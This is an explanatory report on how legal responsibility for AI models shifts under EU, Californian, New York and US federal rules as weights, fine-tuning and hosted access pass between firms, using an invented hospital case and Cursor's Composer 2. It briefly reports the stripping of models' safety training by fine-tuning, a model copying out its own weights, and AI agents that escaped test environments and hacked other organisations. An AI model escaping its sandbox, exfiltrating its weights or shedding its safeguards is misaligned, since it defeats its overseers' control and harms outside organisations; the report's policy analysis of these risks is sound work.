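# Who is responsible for an AI system after its weights or access pass to others

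## How AI models change hands and what control passes with them

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well, and the finished file holds nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the file and powerful enough computers can run the model or alter it. The organisation that trained the model, its original developer, is therefore often only the first of several parties that influence what it does. One company may adapt the model, another may run it for paying customers, and a bank or hospital may use it in its work. If the model then causes harm, which of them should be held responsible depends a good deal on how the model passed from one to the next.

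In the most familiar arrangement, the original developer keeps the model's weights on machines it controls, and customers send text and receive replies over the internet through an application programming interface (API). This is called API access, and a model offered only this way is closed-weight. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and then "inspect, modify and run", as Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* puts it. The usual definition of open source also requires an account of the training data, but none of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) met this requirement. Anyone who downloads such a model can use and change it but cannot rebuild it or find out in full what went into it.

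Other parties can make a new model from an existing one by fine-tuning or distillation. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, and it requires either the weights or an API that offers it as a service. A firm might fine-tune a general model on thousands of discharge letters so that it writes in the style hospitals expect. Anyone other than the original developer who fine-tunes a model is a downstream modifier. In distillation, the distiller asks a model many questions and trains a new model on the answers, which doesn't require the original's weights. The new model picks up much of the original's behaviour but has its own weights.

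### What the original developer keeps

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a company that runs its own model can still monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model after release. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. Toh and Jain want regulators to keep the most capable models off public download, which gives them a reason to stress this loss of control, but the loss follows from how downloading works and does not depend on their policy.

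When something has gone wrong, the most important powers are monitoring how the model is used, refusing a customer, updating the model and switching it off. Who holds them depends on how the model reached its users.

| Route | Who can watch use | Who can refuse a customer | Who can update the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer's own API | Original developer | Original developer | Original developer, for everyone at once | Original developer, for everyone at once |
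| Fine-tuning through that API | Original developer; the modifier sees its own customers | Original developer can refuse the modifier; the modifier can refuse its customers | Original developer changes the base model; the modifier then has to repeat its fine-tuning | Original developer; the modifier can withdraw its own version |
| Resale by a cloud company | Cloud company; original developer as far as the contract allows | Cloud company, within the contract | Original developer supplies a new version, cloud company installs it | Cloud company; original developer by withdrawing the model |
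| Private copy on a customer's machines | Customer | Original developer before delivery; after that the customer decides who uses it | Original developer can offer a new version; the customer may decline it | Customer; original developer only by enforcing the contract |
| Open release | Whoever runs a given copy | Each host, for its own customers; nobody for the model as a whole | Original developer can publish a new version; old copies stay as they are | Each holder, for its own copy; nobody for all copies |
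| Distillation | Original developer sees the questions while the copying lasts; afterwards only the distiller | Distiller, for the new model | Distiller | Distiller |
| Theft | Thief | Thief | Thief | Thief; original developer only for its own copy |

Some companies that resell access to a model are cloud providers that run it on their own machines. Others operate a gateway, which passes requests to whoever runs the model. In both cases, the developer can cut off access for the reseller's customers. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later a US export-control directive took effect, and Anthropic suspended access to comply. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), the model was then unavailable until 1 July on the gateway that Vercel runs for software firms. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, suspending its own service would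 not have disabled the copies people had already downloaded.

When a model is fine-tuned through an API, the original developer keeps more control than the modifier because the altered model never leaves the developer's machines. Safeguards can still be removed this way. Toh and Jain cite work by Zhan and colleagues, who used a closed model's fine-tuning service to strip out its safety training. Toh and Jain argue that the company hosting the model can detect such an attack and cut off the account, but this depends on the company checking and on the training data revealing the attack. They also cite work by Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards too, which a check of the data would probably miss. A modifier with no bad intentions may therefore pass on a less safe model than it received.

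Someone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training cheaply, and nobody upstream can reverse the change. Lermen and colleagues, also cited by Toh and Jain, undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search word "abliterated", a term for models that no longer refuse requests, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

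Giving a customer a private copy of a model leaves the developer with less control than API access but more than open release. The customer holds the weights, and the developer relies on a contract to limit their use. The contract may forbid certain uses, require reports or end on a set date, but the developer has to learn of a breach before it can act, and then has to seek a remedy in court. A private copy can also become public. In early 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week the weights were circulating as an open download.

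Krikorian (2026) argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that a laboratory's power to revoke access is worth little. He is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. He points out that revocation depends on the API contract and not on the model, so it reaches only the laboratory's own customers, as the table shows. His further claim that the people whom the laboratories say they fear "were never customers" is too strong. CBS News reports that Anthropic found customers using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned the accounts and reported them. Still, someone whom Anthropic bans can turn to an open-weight model, and how much that matters depends on how good the open-weight models are.

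Open release divides control over a model rather than ending it. A host, a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it, can monitor its customers and refuse them service just as an original developer can. A joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, described by Help Net Security, warns organisations running open-weight models on their own infrastructure that they may have to supply the safety controls that a closed model's maker would otherwise handle. It also tells them to check the file's cryptographic signature first, because testing how a model behaves cannot establish which model it is. Someone may have modified or repackaged the weights before they arrived, and a hidden change may not show up in ordinary use.

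### How much use runs on open-weight models

Nobody has a full count of open model use. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026), who keeps a public dashboard on the subject, calls the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". Most of the figures in circulation come from gateways, which count the tokens (words or parts of words that a model reads and writes) passing through them.

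On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7% at the end of 2025 to 29% in June 2026. It reached 56% in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and more than 71% in September, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. Spending shifted much less, with open-weight models taking about 23% of the estimated total in September. These figures may not be fully comparable, because the June share counts only four Chinese laboratories that serve their own models, a method Vercel calls conservative, and published figures for April differ by two points between editions.

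Use shifted similarly over a longer period on OpenRouter, another gateway. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that closed models from the four leading US laboratories fell from 64% of its tokens in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Their use still grew nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, but total use grew faster. Much of the remaining 77% must be open-weight, though not all of it is. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight.

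Gateways are only part of the market, though, and probably an unrepresentative part, because developers who use them can easily switch to a cheaper model. OpenRouter carried 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026 (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026). Google's API alone handles nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026), or about 320 trillion a week, presumably almost all on closed models.

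The gateways also miss a large volume of open-model use. Lambert reports that Fireworks, a host that specialises in open models, serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models its customers have customised. That is some 280 trillion a week, more than all of OpenRouter, and every token involves at least an original developer, a modifier and a host. Use on a customer's own hardware does not appear in any figures, and no outside company can observe it. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) expects a growing share of use to move there. The true share of open-weight use is therefore unknown, though it is large by volume and a good deal smaller by money.

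### Four parties and one patient

In an invented case, Company A, in the United States, trains a model, M, and publishes the weights. Training takes 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations), the usual measure of the computing effort behind a model. Company B, in France, downloads M and fine-tunes it with a further 4 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over a quarter of what A used and far more than most fine-tuning needs. Company C, in Singapore, hosts B's version and sells API access to it. D, a German hospital, buys that access and uses the model in treating patients. The model gives a wrong answer, and a patient is harmed.

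After publication, A can do almost nothing about this. It can release a better version of M, but B is free to ignore it, and A may not know that B exists. B knows what it changed and can send C a correction. C sees the requests as they arrive and can cut D off or shut the model down for all its customers, but it may know very little about how the model behaves in medicine. D can stop using the model and is the only one of the four who has met the patient. C and D can therefore stop the model's use, but most of the knowledge of how it was made lies with A and B.

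Now suppose that A never publishes M. B fine-tunes it through A's API, so the altered model stays on A's machines. C sells access to B's version by passing requests along, and D uses it as before. The same wrong answer reaches the same patient. But A could have examined B's training data, can see the requests that come in through C (though perhaps not that a hospital sent them), and can suspend B or C or retire M. If responsibility follows from having trained the model, A is equally responsible in both cases, but if it follows from control, A has a large share of the responsibility in this case and almost none in the first.

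Californian and European law use "deploy" differently. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 uses it to mean making a model available to others to use or modify. In the European Union's AI Act, a deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority. In the Californian sense, A deploys M when it publishes the weights, and the hospital deploys nothing. In the European sense, the hospital is the deployer, and A is one only if it also uses M in its own work. A rule that "the deployer must monitor the model" would therefore bind an American software company under the Californian definition and a German hospital under the European one. This is true whether the weights are open or closed, since A also makes M available to others by offering it through an API.

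## Duties that attach when a model is released

The European Union, California and New York all impose duties on a company when it first lets others have its model. At that point the company has usually trained the model itself, knows how it did so and holds the only copies, so it is the obvious one to regulate. Choosing whom to regulate is harder when one firm trains a model and another puts its name on it, or when the firm that trained it never dealt with the country where people use it.

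In a simpler version of the invented case, B, the French company, is not involved. C, the host in Singapore, runs M exactly as A published it, and D, the German hospital, buys access from C.

### Who counts as the provider in Europe

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, which are products built around a model, such as a chatbot or a tool that drafts discharge letters. The model rules apply only to providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms can build into many kinds of product. Deployers have duties only under the system rules.

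Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available on the EU market for the first time, and making it available means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity. A company can be a provider wherever it is based, even if it gives its model away. Because only the first supply counts, a firm that later passes on the same model does not place it on the market again.

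The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply these definitions to examples. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. M's training took far more compute than that.

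A retailer that pays a laboratory to train a model and then releases it under its own name is the provider, because it had the model developed and put it on the market. If a consortium has a model built for it, the provider is usually the coordinator, but sometimes the consortium itself.

A company that develops a model and uploads it to a repository such as Hugging Face remains the provider and keeps the provider's duties. The repository does not become the provider by storing the file and distributing copies. The upload itself places the model on the market if people in the EU can download it.

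The Commission also counts a model's first appearance on a cloud service as placing it on the market. It does not name the provider in this example, but under its rule for supply inside the EU, a firm that develops a model and makes it available there to another firm is the model's provider. A laboratory that sells its model through a European cloud company is therefore the provider, and the cloud company is not. This probably holds even if the cloud company sells the model under its own brand, because the laboratory has already supplied it. A firm that builds the model into a product may be the provider of that product, with separate duties under the rules for AI systems.

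Under the guidelines, a company places a model on the market, even without giving it to anyone, if it uses the model internally in a process that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model and used it only to screen loan applicants in Europe would probably be placing it on the market.

### Developers that exclude the EU

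A developer can have duties under EU rules even if it supplies its model outside the EU. If an American laboratory supplies a model to a Brazilian software firm, which builds it into an accounting program and sells the program in Spain, the Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market once the program goes on sale there, and the laboratory as the model's provider. Otherwise a model could reach European users through a foreign product without anyone having to comply with the rules.

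The laboratory can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover distribution and use of the model on the EU market, including its use in products meant for that market. If the Brazilian firm sells its program in Spain anyway, it becomes the provider of both the model and the program.

The reason is that making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market. A developer that has forbidden both has not done this, but the firm that brings the model into the EU has. The Commission also wants every general-purpose model in use in the EU to have a provider.

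This guarantees that someone is responsible for the model, but that party may be unable to do what the Act requires. The Brazilian firm would owe a summary of the content used in training, though it took no part in the training and may have no way to find out what was used. If a firm becomes a provider by altering a model, the Commission limits its duties to the alteration, but it does not limit the duties of a firm that builds an unaltered model into a product. The original developer loses little besides sales by excluding the EU. The guidelines do not specify how a developer must make this exclusion, or whether it may rely on a licence term when it knows that Europeans keep downloading the file.

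In the invented case, A has excluded nobody, so A is M's provider in Europe from the day people there can download it. C is not M's provider, because it neither developed M nor had someone else develop it. D is a deployer, and may also be the provider of a system if its own staff built the clinical tool on C's API.

Suppose A's licence had clearly excluded the EU, but C sold access to D anyway. If C sells a finished medical assistant, C becomes M's provider. If C sells only API access and the hospital's technicians connect it to the patient records, the guidelines seem to make D, the hospital, the provider because it put the system into service. The hospital would then owe the same duties as the laboratory that trained M. The Commission seems unlikely to enforce those duties against a hospital, but the wording does not rule this out, so a careful hospital would check the licence before buying.

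### What the open-source exemption removes

Articles 53 to 55 of the EU AI Act set out most of the provider's duties, and Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission of the most capable models. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model is one "with systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

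| Duty of the model's provider | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to firms that build the model into systems | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
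| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

Many models described as open will fail these conditions. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model must be public. A research-only licence does not qualify, and neither does one that requires a further licence once a product passes a certain number of users. A licence that excluded Europeans would presumably fail too. A developer may sell optional support, but it may not charge for access, offer the model only on its own paid or advertising-funded site, or collect personal data in exchange, except for security. It may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety,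 provided the ban is proportionate and does not single out particular groups of users.

The exemption rests on two arguments. The first is that open models help research and the economy. The second is that a developer that has published the weights, architecture and usage information has already been transparent. That argument does not extend to the training data, because weights reveal little about it, so the requirements for a copyright policy and a training summary still apply.

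This argument also partly explains why the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Their providers have extra duties to find and reduce dangers, and publishing the weights does neither. If anything, it makes that work more urgent, because the developer cannot withdraw or correct the copies afterwards. The argument explains less well why these providers must also meet the documentation duties from which other open providers are exempt, since their weights are just as public. One plausible reason is that officials and product builders need test results and an account of the training to judge a powerful model, and the weights contain neither in readable form.

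The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and M's training took fifteen times that. A may try to persuade the Commission that M is not among the most advanced models. That benchmark rises as the field advances, so a model can exceed the compute threshold and still lag well behind. But A has to provide the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. A also cannot argue that M's safeguards make it safe, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to take a model off its list of systemic-risk models. This seems right for an open-weight model, because a downloader can remove the safeguards cheaply.

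A therefore has every duty in the right-hand column, including the duty to track and report serious incidents. Such incidents include malfunctions that lead, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, so the injury to D's patient could well be one. But A may never hear of the case. The Act requires A to track its model for as long as people use it, and requires no more of a developer that has kept its weights and can still see how people use the model.

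### Enforcement since August 2026

The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to demand documents and test models. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall order against A would cover A's own file but not the copies on C's machines or anybody else's.

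The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings, dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. One set covered safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models, among others. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor joined informal talks with the office. An open licence would not have excused these companies, since the exemption does not cover the training summary.

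Firms that build systems on somebody else's model can start an inquiry too. Article 89 lets them complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has opened a channel for these complaints. If C had built a medical assistant on M and A had refused to give C documentation, C could use that channel.

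The most serious case so far concerns developers rather than anyone downstream. In October the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents in which their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

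Little has changed yet for D. National authorities, not the AI Office, supervise most AI systems, and an amending package called the AI Omnibus has postponed the rules for high-risk ones. Those rules start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A tool that advises on treatment is probably a medical device, so the later date would apply. Until then the Act does not require D to monitor a high-risk system or have trained staff oversee it, though other law on hospitals and medical devices may.

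### California and New York

The American state laws cover fewer companies and require less of them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a frontier developer as a person who has trained one or begun to. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others, which includes offering an API or publishing the weights, but not giving the model to someone mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it.

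Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Whether or not they are releasing a model, these larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models in-house.

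New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's definitions of frontier developer and "deploy" almost word for word. It differs from California's law mainly in enforcement. A frontier developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with the state's financial regulator and renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model is transferred. Selling the model outright would therefore require a new statement, but publishing its weights presumably would not, because the developer still owns the model.

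*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that companies which only use, license or host other firms' models are not frontier developers. New York's statute doesn't state this explicitly, but these companies fall outside it because they have not trained any models, which is also why hosts fall outside California's act. One clause in New York's statute is looser, penalising "any person" who "develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement, and hosts certainly operate models. But the penalty covers only statements that the section requires, and the section requires them only of large frontier developers, so the firm's reading is very likely right.

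M took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so A is a frontier developer in both states. A must produce the transparency report whether it publishes M or sells access to it, because neither state's definition of deployment distinguishes the two and neither state has an exemption for open models like the European one. C deploys M, in the statutory sense, each time it signs up a customer, but it has no duty to report because it is not a frontier developer. D does not deploy M at all.

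C's business may still affect A's duties. New York's act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state, so a host that runs M there could bring A within the law even if A has no New York customers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from large frontier developers. If A's revenue is $500 million or less, it must still publish a transparency report, though the attorney general cannot seek a penalty under that provision if it doesn't.

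The injury to D's patient would not count as a critical safety incident in either state, because one wrong answer that harms one person is not a catastrophe in the statutory sense and is not, on any natural reading, a loss of control. New York's act gives the patient no right to sue, and it expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible.

### The federal testing framework

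The US government instead selects developers by what their models can do. An executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury and two security agencies to devise a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Developers may voluntarily give the government early access to such a model for up to 30 days.

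On 4 August, officials told the leading AI companies that the White House framework for testing AI models would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption to POLITICO (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still secret in September, so outsiders could not check how it defines an open model or how it treats a model that a company offers both as open weights and through hosted access.

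According to these accounts, A could publish M's weights without any federal test, but would be expected to offer M for testing if it sold access through an API and M met the classified threshold. C and D have no role in either case. If the purpose is to catch dangerous abilities before the public has them, exempting open weights seems backwards, because a company that sells access can repair a model after release, while testing an open-weight model does little good after publication.

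There is a case for exempting open models. The framework is aimed at the strongest American models, and Dahlkamp and colleagues describe open models as not yet that capable. The framework is also voluntary, and a Chinese laboratory would be unlikely to submit its model to American security agencies, so including open models might have burdened only the American ones. The administration wants more American open models. A White House official restated its "strong support" for open-weight models on 24 November, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

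How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The August report in the Straits Times described Chinese open models that "rival top offerings from the US". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. His company sells closed models and would gain if its open rivals faced the same tests, but the point about timing holds regardless.

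### Stolen weights

If a thief copies M before A has released it, A has not placed M on the European market, because the Act's definitions depend on supply and a company does not supply what a thief takes from it. A has not deployed M in California or New York either, because deploying there means making a model available, which is also something the developer does. A developer that had already shared its weights with outsiders, as Meta did with its first LLaMA model before it leaked, would have deployed the model before the leak, unless the sharing was mainly for evaluation or development.

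The laws treat theft as a security failure instead. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect them adequately, and the European Commission counts the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident that the provider must report, including when a model copies out its own weights. In California and New York, theft is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If someone stole M and no one had yet been killed or injured, A might have to report the theft to EU regulators but not to either state. Both states still require large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they secure unreleased weights, and New York can penalise a developer that fails to follow its own framework.

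A weakness of the European duty is that it binds providers, and a company that has released nothing is arguably not one yet. The Commission partly addresses this. It treats a model's life as beginning with the main training run and expects notification before training ends if the developer can foresee crossing the threshold. It may also count important internal use as placing the model on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who goes further, saying that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

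Some lawyers dispute this, and the remark was about agents that broke into other organisations' systems, not about stolen weights. But if an effect on the EU market is enough, stolen weights running in Europe would also qualify, and A could become responsible for a release it did not make.

A thief who sells access to a stolen copy of M is also hard to classify, because someone who neither developed the model nor had it developed does not meet the definition of provider. The Commission's rule for developers that exclude the EU does not help, since it presupposes that the developer supplied the model to somebody. If C unknowingly bought the stolen weights and built a medical assistant on them, C could be the provider of the assistant, but on a literal reading the model inside it would have no provider.

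## When altering a model makes someone else responsible for it

When C ran M exactly as A had published it, A was the model's provider in Europe and C was not. In the full version of the case, B downloads M, trains it further with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and supplies the altered model to C. Either A is still responsible for the model, even though A did not finish it, or B has made a new model and is responsible for that one.

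### The one-third rule

The EU AI Act allows that fine-tuning may turn one general-purpose model into another, but it does not define when this happens. The European Commission tried to do so in its 2025 guidelines, which treat a downstream modifier as the provider of the altered model only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The idea comes from EU product law, under which a product may count as new if somebody has overhauled it to change its performance, purpose or type.

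Few companies could apply that test to themselves confidently, so the Commission added a numerical indicator. A modifier becomes a provider if its alteration uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. M took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25. B used 4 × 10^25, about 27% of M's total, so it does not become a provider under this indicator.

The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed number because training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data. The same batch of new data takes ten times as much compute on a model ten times the size, so a fixed number would catch light changes to large models and miss heavy changes to small ones. But with a fraction, the amount of unregulated alteration grows with the size of the model. B's fine-tuning took four times the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes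 systemic risk. B would owe every duty in the Act's rules for models if it had spent that compute on a new model of its own, but it probably owes none of them because it spent the compute on M.

This result depends on B knowing how much compute M's training used. If B cannot be expected to know this and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, where the threshold is 10^25, and about 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. M has systemic risk, so the first figure applies, and B's fine-tuning used twelve times that amount.

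| Compute B uses to alter M | B knows or can estimate M's training compute | B can do neither |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP (the invented case) | Not a provider | Provider |
| 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Provider | Provider |

The fallback is a third of the legal threshold, which is lower than a third of the training compute of any model above that threshold. A modifier of such a model therefore never gains from not knowing the original's compute. The gap between the two limits grows with the compute used to train the original. Training M took fifteen times the threshold, so a modifier that does not know this faces a limit one-fifteenth as high as one that does. A can therefore change B's legal position by publishing M's training compute, but the rule on modifiers does not require A to publish it.

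B may find it hard to claim that it can't estimate M's training compute, because it has M's weights. For large language models of a common design, the Commission approximates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) times the number of training tokens. B can count the parameters in the file. If there are a trillion, B only has to guess how many tokens A used. A guess of 15 trillion would put a third of M's compute at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and make B a provider, while a guess of 40 trillion would put it at 8 × 10^25 and leave B well below the threshold. The Commission does not explain how accurate a guess must be to count as an estimate.

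Even A's own figure may not settle whether B used more than a third of M's training compute, because the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true amount. If M's training really took less than 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is within that margin of A's figure, then B's 4 × 10^25 FLOP was more than a third of it.

If B is below the threshold, the model rules do not require it to document its changes, summarise the data it used or track incidents. Suppose B's fine-tuning caused the wrong answer that harmed D's patient. A has to track incidents involving M, but may not know that B exists. If C builds a medical assistant on B's version, it can ask A for documentation, but A's documents will not describe what B changed.

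The indicator is not conclusive. The Commission promises to assess each case, and it could still find that B had significantly changed M with 27% of the compute. But a company that stays under a published threshold will reasonably assume it has no duties, and the Commission introduced the threshold to make the rule easy to check.

Successive modifiers can also stay below the indicator's threshold without intending to avoid it. Suppose three companies alter M in turn, each adding 4 × 10^25 FLOP to the version it received. Together they use four-fifths as much compute as A did, yet none uses more than a third of M's total. If each company compares its compute with that of the version it received, the limit rises at every step, because the Commission counts the compute behind inherited weights as part of a model's total. B's version would have a total of 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and the next modifier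 could use 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP before becoming a provider.

### What a modifier owes once it is a provider

Suppose B cannot estimate M's compute and so becomes a provider. Its duties on documentation, copyright and training data cover only the alteration. B has to add its changes to the existing technical documentation, apply its copyright policy to its fine-tuning data, and publish a summary of that data. It does not have to find out what A trained M on. If B were based outside the EU, it would also have to appoint a representative there.

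A remains the provider of M. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that the original provider and the modifier may both have to comply.

B's safety duties are harder to limit to its own changes. Because M has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that B's version has it too, so B must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The guidelines explain how the limit applies to documentation, copyright and the training summary, but not how it applies to these safety duties. B could hardly evaluate the danger of its fine-tuning without evaluating the whole model, and it would have to secure a file when A has already published most of the contents. An open licence would not exempt B from these duties, just as it does not exempt A.

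### Fine-tuning through the original developer's API

The one-third rule applies only to downstream companies. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that further training by the original provider, or by someone acting for it, never creates a new model, however much compute it takes. If A uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP to improve M, or hires B to do so, A is still the provider of the same model and must keep the model's documentation up to date. If B does the same work for itself, B becomes a provider.

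It therefore matters who altered the model, which is not obvious when B fine-tunes M through A's API. B picks the data and pays for the training, but the training runs on A's machines and A keeps the fine-tuned model. A footnote in the guidelines leaves such cases to individual assessment and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If that factor is decisive, A is the modifier, B's version is another form of M, and A's duty to evaluate and monitor M covers it.

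That fits what A can do, since it can inspect B's data and withdraw the altered model. But control of the weights is only one factor, and B also resembles a provider in some ways. The Act's definition includes a company that has a model developed and markets it under its own name, which is roughly what B does when it sells a medical version of M through C. If the Commission took that view, the one-third rule would apply to B, but B would probably fall below the threshold because customers rarely buy that much fine-tuning through an API. A could then argue that its duties cover only the unaltered model, even though it alone holds the altered one, but the footnote makes this argument harder to win.

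### A real case: Composer 2

In 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to reach a third of the original compute, though it thought more might do so later. A likely example appeared within a year. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, released a programming model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built from the weights of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that this emerged only after Moonshot's staff had examined Composer 2, and that Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

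According to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor executive Lee Robinson said that Kimi K2.5 accounted for roughly 25% of Composer 2's total training compute and that the rest was Cursor's own. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, which is about nine times the Commission's limit.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) does not give a share, so the figure comes only from Robinson, who may not have counted compute the way the Commission does. Part of Cursor's training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks many times and the training favours the attempts that work. Generating these attempts takes a lot of compute, and some of it may not count, because the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights, unless the model has systemic risk.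 But Cursor would still be over the limit if only an eighth of its compute counted.

The change in the model's abilities supports the same conclusion. On Cursor's own test of programming tasks, drawn from its engineers' work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, where Composer 2 scored 73.7 and Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5 is 73.0. Cursor designed the test with the largest gain, but the Terminal-Bench result alone looks like a significant change in capability.

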